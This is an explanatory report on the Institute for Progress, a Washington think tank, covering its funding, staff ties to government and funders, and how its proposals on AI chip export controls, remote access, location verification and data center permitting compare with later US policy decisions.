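# The Institute for Progress: its influence on US AI policy and its critics

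## What the Institute for Progress is, who funds it and how its people move in and out of government

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C., that develops and promotes changes to US policy on science, technology and industry. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded it in 2022. Both have master's degrees in economics from George Mason University and previously worked at its free-market Mercatus Center and at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats. IFP draws on "progress studies", a loose movement of writers and economists who ask why technology and living standards advance faster in some times and places than in others.

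AI was not among IFP's original subjects. When IFP launched, Stapp told the writer Richard Hanania, in *Thinking About Influence in DC*, that it would begin with biosecurity, high-skilled immigration and metascience, which is the study of how institutions fund and organize research. He thought housing was the most likely addition. The Institute for Progress' *Team* page now lists five areas: metascience, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. AI falls mainly under emerging technology, but the infrastructure staff also work on data centers and the immigration staff work on visas for AI researchers. The oldest AI report on the institute's *Tim Fist* page is from June 2024 and opens a series on building data centers in the United States.

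In spring 2026, IFP still had two chief executives, Stapp and Watney. Watney has since left, Stapp is the sole CEO, and Fist, who used to direct the emerging technology work, is now president. Fist worked in machine-learning engineering and at an AI hardware company before moving into policy at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank. Janet Egan, the new director of emerging technology policy, also worked at CNAS. Egan's research there included the use of compute to govern advanced AI, according to CNAS's *Janet Egan* profile.

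### Compute, export controls and the legal forms of policy

Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which developers use to train and run AI models. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the most powerful chips, and that concentration gives the US government a way to control who gets them. Export controls require a government license before certain goods or technology can go to certain countries or users. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. It can refuse a license, attach conditions to it, or change the performance threshold above which a chip needs one.

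How long a policy lasts depends a good deal on its legal form. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a successor can revoke it with a signature, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's main order on AI. An agency rule binds companies and individuals directly. To repeal one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. Export controls are an exception because Congress exempted BIS from most of that procedure in 2018, so it can issue or withdraw a rule quickly. A statute stays in force until Congress passes another one. Agency guidance, such as a manual that tells visa officers how to read existing law, is much easier to change because the agency can usually rewrite it on its own.

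IFP lists "flexible executive action" among the themes that run through all its work. Executive action has the advantage of speed because it doesn't need sixty votes in the Senate, but the next administration can reverse it just as quickly.

### How IFP tries to change policy

IFP chooses issues by how important they are, how tractable they are now and how few others work on them. Stapp described this to Hanania as "kind of an effective altruist framework", referring to the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. IFP applies the same criteria within a subject. For instance, it would rather clarify the rules of an underused visa than campaign for comprehensive immigration reform in Congress. Stapp admitted that immigration scored badly on tractability but said IFP took it on because so much depended on it.

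The daily work consists of reports, technical help to federal agencies and briefings on Capitol Hill. Stapp put most weight on the work that outsiders do not see. Congress now packs much of its lawmaking into a few bills a year that it must pass, such as the annual defense authorization, and the staff of committees and party leaders control the text. A think tank can offer these busy staff expertise and draft language for goals they already hold, which Stapp called "legislative subsidy", a term from political science. Stapp said an organization that tries to drive the process becomes an annoying voice in the room. The gap in pay also helps explain why congressional offices accept outside help. Stapp put the median House staffer's salary in 2022 at about $58,000, while the Institute for Progress' *Editorial Director* advertisement of 2026 offered at least $175,000, though for a senior post.

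IFP's preference for quiet work rests on an argument known as "Secret Congress", which Stapp and Watney took from the writers Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon. When a proposal gets constant cable news coverage, one party adopts it and the other opposes it, so bills that few people discuss have a better chance of passing. Stapp and Watney add that an idea with no public profile gets dropped when negotiators start cutting, so a proposal needs enough attention to persuade staff that it is a priority, but not enough to provoke a partisan fight. Hanania objected that the theory fits poorly with democratic ideals, since it works best when voters do not notice. It also suits visa guidance, which can stay obscure, better than the sale of Nvidia chips to China, which cannot. IFP has argued about chip sales in public, with a series of reports by Fist, Saif Khan and others.

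*The Think Tank New Breed*, an April 2026 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast with Watney as a guest, described IFP as pulling "the rope sideways," meaning it looks for changes on which neither party has yet taken a side. The other guest came from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank that builds its coalition on the right. Watney also argued that whoever writes a policy brief should be the one to pitch it to Congress.

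IFP measures itself by "counterfactual policy impact", which the job advertisement defines as "policy outcomes that would not have otherwise happened". IFP's methods make it hard for outsiders to check whether it meets this demanding standard. Help with a bill's wording leaves no public trace, and IFP likes to approach staff together with other think tanks, as "a chorus of voices" in Stapp's phrase, which makes its own influence hard to isolate. Stapp conceded to Hanania at the start that it is extremely hard to measure whether a think tank's output affected a policy.

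### Funding

IFP lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) among its supporters. It takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments. Most of its funding is unrestricted, meaning that donors do not tie it to a particular project. Stapp argues for unrestricted funding on the grounds that program managers at foundations like things they can show their superiors, such as a webinar or a forty-page paper promised a year ahead, whether or not anyone in government needs it by the time it arrives.

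IFP's refusal of corporate money matters particularly for AI, because chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers all stand to gain or lose from the policies it writes about. Foundations could still influence IFP, since even those that give unrestricted grants decide whether to renew them. IFP's list of supporters does not give amounts, so readers cannot judge from it how much IFP depends on any one of them.

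Coefficient Giving's role has become more complicated because former IFP staff now hold senior positions there. Its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, published on July 9, 2026, announced that Watney would oversee the grantmaker's work on US AI policy, its Abundance & Growth Fund and its government relations. He had managed IFP's emerging technology team along with metascience and immigration, according to Coefficient Giving's *Caleb Watney* profile. Luke Muehlhauser, who previously ran the US AI policy grants, helped recruit Watney and may still make some of those grants, but the plan is for Watney to take over all of that work in time. Matt Clancy, who directs the Abundance & Growth Fund, also used to work at IFP.

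An early funder of IFP has therefore put an IFP founder in charge of grants in IFP's own field. In its announcement, the funder does not mention any recusal from decisions about IFP. It credits IFP with "an incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact" but cites no particular policy. This is the considered view of people who have followed IFP's work for years and had reason to ask hard questions before funding it, but they are also praising their own grantee while welcoming its founder to the staff.

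### Who has moved where

Saif Khan is the most senior former official on IFP's AI staff. IFP's *Saif Khan* page lists three government posts: director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, where the work covered semiconductors and AI; counselor for critical and emerging technologies to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes BIS; and senior adviser to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The page gives no dates, though the committee has existed only since January 2023. Khan thus worked close to chip policy in both the White House and the Commerce Department before writing about it for IFP.

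Amy Nice, an immigration lawyer, joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in June 2021 and, according to the Institute for Progress' *Amy Nice* page, led the Biden administration's immigration policy for scientists and engineers through January 2023. She then went to IFP. In *How to Reform High Skilled Immigration*, an interview in IFP's newsletter Statecraft, Nice described arriving at OSTP on her first day with a list of problems to fix, including four priorities. She wanted more fields of study to qualify graduates for an extended period of work in the United States, and she wanted companies to be able to host foreign researchers on exchange visas. She also wanted clear guidance on the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability and on the national interest waiver, which lets some immigrants apply for a green card without an employer. None of these changes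 needed Congress. Nice said of the resulting policies that "they probably wouldn't have happened if I wasn't there".

If Nice is right, the counterfactual impact came from an official who had not yet joined IFP. The dates also support this, since the administration announced its O-1 changes only days before Stapp recorded the launch interview with Hanania. Nice's later publications at IFP include a July 2024 report on how the 2022 waiver guidance, which she had helped to write, had streamlined the green card process. A reader who compared IFP's immigration papers with federal policy without checking the dates would find a close match and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the papers had shaped the policy.

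Arnab Datta, the director of infrastructure policy, previously worked for Senator Michael Bennet and clerked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the Institute for Progress' *Arnab Datta* page. Egan formerly worked in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

The people documented as leaving IFP went to organizations outside government. Watney went to a funder, and Pavan Venkatakrishnan, formerly an infrastructure fellow, went to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), as its *Pavan Venkatakrishnan* page shows. There is no documented case of an IFP employee leaving for a federal post under either Biden or Trump. Staff biographies are incomplete and might omit a short or unannounced appointment, but on present evidence people move from government to IFP rather than the reverse.

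Dean Ball, who played a large part in drafting the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy program of July 2025, was never on IFP's staff. He joined OSTP from FAI in April 2025 and returned to FAI in August, as Grace Dille reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. IFP and FAI are close, and FAI's Zachary Graves sits on IFP's board. Ball therefore plausibly knew IFP's work well, but these ties don't show that the plan was IFP's work.

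People who join IFP from government know which legal authority an agency can use and which former colleagues will take their calls. They do not give IFP a vote in government decisions, and this distinction matters for the main criticism of money in AI policy.

### The criticism of a single donor network

Critics of AI policymaking in Washington have argued that one circle of donors, tied to effective altruism, pays both for the research and for many of the people who turn it into policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* makes this argument in detail about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional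 offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. One fellow worked on export controls at BIS. Another worked for Senator Jim Banks, who later introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for top-end chips. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called such placements a conflict of interest.

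Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that the host office decides what a fellow does. It also denied screening applicants for their views. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that some fellows doubt the case for export controls. These replies address the charge that Horizon directs its fellows, but they do less to address the worry that a donor can shape policy merely by choosing which kinds of expertise Congress gets for free. However, the newspaper did not establish that the fellow in Banks's office had any role in the bill, and the office did not answer when asked.

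The article does not name IFP, but its argument could be extended to IFP with some support from the shared funder, the sympathy for export controls and Khan's earlier fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where two of Horizon's leaders also worked. The criticism about staffing fits IFP poorly, because Horizon pays people while they work in government, whereas Khan and Nice held their government posts before joining IFP. The criticism about money fits better, and Watney's appointment has strengthened it. In response, IFP can point to three other named foundations, its ban on corporate gifts and the freedom that unrestricted grants allow. Watney said on joining Coefficient Giving that its work takes "a rare balance of ambition and pluralism". Whether its grants show that pluralism will depend on how many go to people who disagree with IFP.

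### How to test a claim of influence

IFP's private work leaves little public evidence, so a claim that it changed a particular policy has to be tested with four questions that outsiders can answer.

One test of IFP's influence is whether its proposal was public before the government's decision. Nice's 2024 report on the waiver fails this test because it commented on something the government had already done. The publication date is a conservative measure, since IFP may have briefed officials weeks earlier, but a private briefing that nobody has described cannot count as evidence.

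Agreement between a policy and an institute proposal on a broad aim, such as building data centers faster, is weak evidence of influence when both parties profess that aim. An unusual legal mechanism, a specific number or a phrase that appears in both texts is much stronger evidence.

A citation in a rule, or a remark by the official who drafted it, is stronger evidence of IFP's influence than a statement from IFP or its funders, who benefit from the credit.

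IFP sent the White House its recommendations for the AI Action Plan in March 2025, four months before the plan came out, which was early enough to have influenced it. But IFP was answering an open call for comments, and in April it published an analysis of what other respondents had asked for. Where many of them wanted the same measure, the government might well have adopted it without IFP. Agreement from allied think tanks that share a donor or a board member with IFP is weak evidence of wider demand, because it may reflect a joint campaign.

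## Chip export controls: what the institute argued and what Washington did

IFP's influence is easier to check on chip policy than in its less public work, because its reports on chips are public and dated. The US government has also changed its position several times on which chips China may buy, so there are many decisions to compare with those reports.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, when IFP was in its first year and not yet publishing on AI. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). IFP has no documented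 role in either policy, and Saif Khan did his government work on chips before joining the institute.

### The H20 letter

Nvidia has designed chips that fall just below the performance thresholds in the export rules, including the H20, which went on sale in China in early 2024. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim explained that Nvidia had given the H20 the best available memory because the rules did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. That speed matters most for inference, or running a trained model.

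In spring 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) paper *The H20 Problem* called on BIS to stop orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20 chips, worth $16 billion. IFP argued that the orders probably broke an existing rule, which bars US companies from shipping such chips to China for use in a "supercomputer" above a certain size. To stay below that size, the buyers would have had to scatter the chips over some 500 data centers. IFP therefore recommended that BIS send an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that particular exports need a license and doesn't require a new rule. Shortly after the paper came out, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions.

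This is the closest match between an IFP proposal and a government decision on chips, since both concern the same chip and rely on the same legal tool and reasoning. But the paper may not have prompted the decision. The government gave notice before Nvidia disclosed it, and possibly before the paper was published. IFP itself cited reports that BIS might already have H20 regulations ready. Heim said that many Biden officials had wanted to act on the chip but ran out of time amid disagreements. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek's success also persuaded some observers that controls should cover inference chips. The government would probably have restricted the H20 without IFP, though the paper may have strengthened the legal case.

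Later in 2025 the administration reversed the restriction, saying it would grant licenses for the H20. Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying the chip.

### The B30A report and its arithmetic

By autumn 2025 Nvidia was lobbying to sell China a much stronger chip, the B30A, from Blackwell, its newest generation at the time. IFP responded on October 25 with *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), its most detailed attempt to quantify what the United States would lose from a sale.

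Nvidia's best chip at the time, the B300, has two processor dies and eight stacks of memory. Press reports described the B30A as half of that at about half the price. Halving a chip does little to hold back a large buyer, because AI developers link thousands of chips into clusters and can buy twice as many. IFP calculated that, compared with a B300 cluster of equal computing power, a B30A cluster would need twice the spending on networking, about 1.1 times as much on servers and 0.8 times as much on energy. In a typical training cluster, servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%, so the B30A cluster would cost 1.24 times as much overall. IFP rounds this to 20% extra and thinks Chinese subsidies could easily cover it. These are estimates for a chip that Nvidia had not released, and IFP inferred the server prices from older models.

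To estimate the compute advantage, IFP counted only chips made in 2026, measured in B300-equivalents. It expected US companies to produce 6.89 million, mostly in Taiwanese factories, and Chinese companies to produce 167,000. It assumed that the United States would keep 75% of the American chips that did not go to China and that the rest would go to partner countries. Under a ban with no smuggling, the United States would gain 5.17 million B300-equivalents, 31 times as many as China.

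If China instead smuggles 4% of US output, it gains another 276,000. With fixed supply, every chip that goes to China is one fewer for everyone else, so the American share drops to 4.96 million and the ratio to 11.2. IFP also ran each case with supply that expands to meet Chinese demand, which made little difference.

| Case for 2026 | China's gain from US companies (B300-equivalents) | US advantage, expanding supply | US advantage, fixed supply |
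|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, 4% smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative legal sales | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline legal sales | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive legal sales | 3.1 million | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

IFP based its sales volumes on rough precedents. In the conservative case, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, which was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The baseline figure of 45% comes from the chipmaking equipment industry, where China stockpiled so heavily in 2024 that several suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue there. China comes out ahead only if the 45% applies to every US chip company, including Google and Amazon. Those two generally rent out their chips rather than sell them, so that case is better read as an outer limit than as a forecast.

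### How far to trust the 31

The ratio of 31 depends heavily on IFP's estimate of China's own output, which is small and uncertain. IFP averaged two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents, and added 50% for other Chinese companies. The lower forecast alone would give a ratio of about 56, and the higher one about 22. If Chinese output were double IFP's estimate, the ratio would fall from 31 to 15.5. The same doubling would only move the conservative sales case from 4.0 to 3.5, because most of China's new compute in that case is American. IFP's warning about unrestricted sales is therefore less sensitive to the output estimate than its headline figure for a ban.

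The smuggling figure has held up reasonably well. IFP derived the 4% from a CNAS estimate that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Based on the power draw of Nvidia's servers, that would be roughly 310,000 B300-equivalents if all the chips were H200s and 795,000 if all were B300s. A steady 4% from 2024 through 2026 comes to about 460,000, well inside that range. A ban without smuggling, however, seems never to have existed.

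A bigger gap in the model is remote access. IFP assigned each chip to the country that acquires it, so the chips in a Malaysian data center count as a partner's even if Alibaba rents all of them. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If Chinese companies rented a tenth of the chips that IFP assigned to partners, their new compute would double and the figure of 31 would again fall to about 15.

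One year's chip production is also a poor measure of the computing power each country already has. IFP's own report put the American lead in existing AI supercomputing capacity at about five to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. It expected the American figure to be 6 times the Chinese one in 2027, or 12 times if Washington seriously enforced controls on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the licenses for H200 sales. These figures are consistent with IFP's, because a lopsided year of production changes the total only gradually. But a Chinese company can train a model on any chip it can use, whatever its age, so Rhodium's ratio is the better guide to what the two countries can do with AI.

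Rhodium nonetheless found that strict enforcement doubles the gap, which supports IFP on the direction of the effect. It also found that under strict controls, the ratio in 2030 would depend mostly on how fast China's own factories expand. It would be 17 if they expand slowly and 5 if they expand fast. IFP had reached a similar view and called for a ban on selling China the immersion lithography machines that print advanced chips. Whether selling chips to China would slow its factories' expansion is a separate dispute.

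### One refusal and one approval

In August 2025 Donald Trump said he might let China have a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. In November, within weeks of IFP's report, he refused. Given the timing, IFP could have influenced the decision, but a yes-or-no decision has no distinctive wording to trace back to IFP, and nobody who was in the discussions has publicly credited it.

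The next decision went against IFP. On December 7, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) published *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, which examined the H200, the best chip in Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. They pointed out that Hoppers still made up most of the computing power in 18 of the 20 largest publicly documented clusters, and that a Chinese developer could match an American training cluster with H200s at about 50% extra cost. The next day the news site Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow the sales.

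IFP gives two sets of H200 estimates because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and Hoppers cannot. The 4-bit format is faster but less precise, and developers were only starting to use it. If they kept to 8-bit numbers, the United States would add 1.3 to 4.0 times as much new compute as China under unrestricted H200 sales. If they made full use of the 4-bit format, the range would be 2.1 to 6.7. (The report's summary puts the bottom of the overall range at 1.2.) With neither sales nor smuggling, the ratio would be between 21 and 49.

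The approval included a cap. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, estimated it at 900,000 H200-equivalents, rising at first by 150,000 a quarter as Nvidia and AMD sold more chips to American customers. At IFP's conversion rate, 900,000 H200s equal about 237,000 B300s. If all of them had arrived in 2026, the ratio in IFP's October model would have fallen from 31 to about 13 without smuggling, and from about 11 to between 7 and 8 with it. That is a substantial loss, and the cap alone exceeds a year of Chinese production, but the effect is much milder than in IFP's unrestricted cases. Actual deliveries could also be lower than the cap.

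The White House already had the idea of limiting quantity when IFP published its October report, which quoted an adviser there as saying the administration would approve weaker chips only in quantities that preserved the American advantage. The cap therefore did not necessarily come from IFP's argument about total compute. IAPS did, however, use IFP's estimate of Chinese production to judge the size of the cap.

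The two decisions suggest that IFP did not persuade the administration of its central point. Trump explained the Blackwell refusal by saying that only the United States would have the most advanced chips. Khan and colleagues argued that the total amount of compute matters too, however old the chips. If the administration had accepted this, it would have found it hard to refuse the B30A and then approve the H200 in large numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes mixed signals in January 2026, when H200 licensing opened a route to China just as Congress was becoming interested in closing off remote access.

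### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

IFP's H20 paper also proposed catching smugglers with delay-based location verification, in which a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the response time shows the farthest the chip could be from the server. This is precise enough to tell which country the chip is in, and IFP wrote that existing chips could do it without extra hardware.

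IFP suggested easier export terms for chips that can report their location and tighter ones for chips that cannot, at least in countries where smuggling is common, rather than forcing chip companies to add the feature. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, sets out a similar scheme in more detail but excludes China and Russia from the easier terms because a determined government might defeat the safeguards.

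In July 2025 the AI Action Plan recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features", and members of Congress from both parties welcomed it, as TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reported. The recommendation matches IFP's earlier proposal fairly specifically, but BIS had adopted the idea before both. IFP's H20 paper notes that BIS already required location verification for one type of export authorization and had named the delay-based method as a way to do it. IFP can claim to have promoted the technique at a useful moment, but not to have introduced the government to it. The recommendation also left out the lighter controls that were IFP's distinctive contribution.

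The Chip Security Act would go further and require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations. IFP's October report mentioned the bill as an example of enforcement strong enough to stop smuggling, although IFP's own proposal relied on incentives. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* defended the bill by pointing to a $2.5 billion smuggling indictment involving the server maker Supermicro. Export compliance relies on paper declarations, and relabeling boxes in a rented warehouse was enough to defeat it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill with bipartisan support, and it was still moving through Congress in late April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

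The GAIN AI Act would put American buyers ahead of foreign ones. The reasoning behind it matches a warning IFP gave in all three chip papers, that when factories are at capacity, chips for China come at the expense of customers in the United States and allied countries. But any American company waiting for chips could have supplied the same reasoning. When IAPS examined the H200 policy, several chip bills were pending and no statute prevented the administration from approving Blackwells too.

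### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could usually rent one abroad. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19. As Morrison Foerster explains, exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 200 Nvidia B300 chips reach it, so the rule covers even small clusters. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

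The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, which had not been enforced since May 2025.

IFP has a weak claim to credit for any of this. None of the five recommendations in *The H20 Problem* deals with remote access. IFP's B30A report even listed American cloud companies' loss of Chinese customers among the costs of selling chips to China, which treats remote access partly as business worth keeping. The strongest evidence is BIS's (2026) announcement that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

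Events at Nvidia explain the timing better. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. According to Rhodium, reports in November said that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department had also delayed for months adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive US goods, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned at the board's request. On November 23 Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities, and the board reinstated Huang the same day, saying that input from the US government had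 left it confident he posed no security risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but the idea was older. In August, Gear Live relayed a report by The Information that Commerce was drafting controls on remote access and might show them to industry groups in September. The scandal probably sped up a rule that was already being drafted and helped the Treasury take control of it.

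The rule does not cover every form of remote access. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* had objected that the law lets BIS regulate the movement of goods, software and technology, and that controlling rentals would break with longstanding policy. BIS avoided much of this problem by attaching the license requirement to the chips. But a chip in an American data center has not been exported, and Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

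The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to cloud computing. The House passed it with bipartisan support, Tom's Hardware reported in *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies from accessing export-controlled American*, and in early December 2026 Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation. IAPS warns in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that, depending on the final wording, BIS could gain the power to restrict foreign access to American AI models as well as the chips that run them.

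## Data center permitting and skilled immigration: proposals compared with policy

IFP's AI work also covers building permits, electricity and visas, because chips that stay in the United States are of little use until companies can power them and hire people to work on them.

### Why a data center can wait years for power

In *Special Compute Zones*, an early 2025 policy playbook from the Institute for Progress, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta argue that a shortage of round-the-clock power is the main obstacle to building the largest AI data centers in the United States. They note that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly trained on 25,000 chips that drew about 30 megawatts, and that Microsoft and OpenAI later planned a single supercomputer that would draw up to 5,000 megawatts, the output of several nuclear power plants.

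A developer that wants this much power from the grid often needs a new transmission line, which takes ten years on average. The United States added about 4,000 miles of lines in 2013 and now adds closer to 500 a year. Datta (2025), in *Compute in America*, blamed permitting delays and the risk of lawsuits rather than a lack of energy. He cited the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, whose developers spent about a decade seeking approval.

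Companies can avoid the wait by generating power on site. A gas plant can take as little as three years, although turbine makers have long backlogs. Speed matters far more to these companies than the price of electricity. IFP estimated that a data center's capital cost was about $45,000 per Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, while electricity cost about $552 per chip a year.

Federal environmental review can add to the delay. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), agencies must study the effects of a "major federal action", such as leasing land or funding a project, before they approve it. The most demanding study is an environmental impact statement, which can take years. A shorter environmental assessment is enough when serious harm is unlikely, and an agency can skip both for activities it has placed under a "categorical exclusion" because they normally have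 little effect. NEPA is purely procedural, so an agency may approve a harmful project if it has studied the harm properly. But opponents can sue over an inadequate study, which encourages agencies to write longer ones, a pattern IFP calls the "litigation doom loop".

NEPA usually doesn't apply to a data center on private land that needs no federal money or permit. The developer still has to deal with zoning boards, state regulators and the local utility. Building on federal land avoids much of this local control but requires a federal lease, which triggers a NEPA review. IFP wanted developers to be able to use federal land without going through that long review.

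### IFP's bargain with AI companies

The playbook was the last part of a series on AI data centers. The series overview, the Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024), aimed to get the data centers built in the United States, power them with new energy technologies and protect the AI inside them from theft. The playbook proposed "special compute zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Training doesn't have to happen near users, so the government could put the zones wherever power was easiest to supply, such as on federal land, beside nuclear plants, at retiring coal plants or above good geothermal resources. A White House "czar" would coordinate the agencies, which would first list suitable land.

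IFP proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Title I would let the government give data centers priority for gas turbines and transformers. Title III allows lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and IFP thought this might let agencies waive NEPA review and override state and local zoning. IFP acknowledged that this would break with practice, since earlier projects under the act had gone through NEPA review.

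IFP listed other shortcuts. Agencies could use NEPA's emergency procedures, keep studies of classified projects secret (which would make lawsuits harder), or get the Secretary of Defense to exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act. The first two relied on regulations that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality moved to repeal in February 2025. But IFP cited them again in its March submission on the AI Action Plan.

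A more modest IFP proposal dealt with federal loans. The Energy Department has to finish a NEPA review before it can pay out any of a loan, so a company building a small nuclear reactor may first have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design and licensing. IFP suggested categorical exclusions for design, site studies and early purchases of materials, so that the department could release money in stages and share the risk.

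IFP wanted to support every energy source. It expected gas to supply most of the power at first, but a gas plant can take nearly 20 years to pay for itself, while the chips it powers last about four. A company might switch to cheaper power long before recovering the plant's cost. IFP was especially hopeful about enhanced geothermal, which fractures hot rock and pumps water through it. One injection well and two production wells yield about 10 megawatts, so 5 gigawatts would take 1,500 wells. The oil and gas industry could drill that many within five years, though nobody had yet shown that the technology works at this scale.

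In return for this help, companies would have to protect their models against the best state-backed hackers. IFP argued that companies underinvest in security because any company that slows down to secure its models properly falls behind its rivals, and that faster access to power would make the expense worthwhile. The government would set standards, screen staff, test defenses with simulated attacks and share intelligence.

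### Biden's order and Trump's

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, Biden signed the executive order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each that companies could lease. Construction was meant to start by January 2026, with full operation by the end of 2027. Companies had to match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power. The Defense Department was to do a single study of the environmental effects common to AI data centers, which reviews of individual sites could build on, and agencies were to look for categorical exclusions.

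Biden's order also required companies on federal sites to follow government standards for protecting buildings, equipment and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It required them to report their investors and sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help test models for national security risks.

IFP published the playbook after this order. It called the order a good start but said it lacked a full plan for faster permits and scarce turbines, wrongly allowed only clean power, and required too little security. An earlier part of the series, from October 2024, could have influenced Biden's staff, but IFP was not alone in proposing the main ideas. The AI developer Anthropic also proposed leasing Defense and Energy Department land and conducting a single broad NEPA review.

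Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, with his own order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and the equipment and power plants that serve them. Agencies had ten days to list categorical exclusions that might apply, and the Council on Environmental Quality was to coordinate new ones. The order presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA, which goes further than IFP's loan proposal. It also opens federal land to these projects and uses FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal permits and publishes a timetable for each project.

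Trump dropped the clean power requirement, as IFP had asked. His order names only sources that can run on demand, such as gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, while IFP's strategy also included solar power with batteries. The order does not create a czar or 5-gigawatt zones, and it does not use the Defense Production Act.

Most importantly for IFP, Trump's order grants faster permits without requiring anything like Biden's security conditions, which IFP had wanted to be stricter. Agencies can still negotiate security terms in individual leases. But without a common standard, a company that spends heavily on security remains at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, which is the problem IFP set out to solve.

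The provisions that do match are weak evidence of influence. Biden's order had included federal sites and categorical exclusions before the playbook appeared, and Trump would have allowed natural gas without IFP's urging. Trump's order omits IFP's more distinctive ideas.

### What companies have built on federal sites

By late 2026, companies had announced very large projects on federal sites but had not finished any AI data center under either order. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found no completed data centers or delivered power that it could attribute to the AI Action Plan as of August 27, and no measurable reduction in permitting times. The review's main explanation was that infrastructure has become hard to build in the United States.

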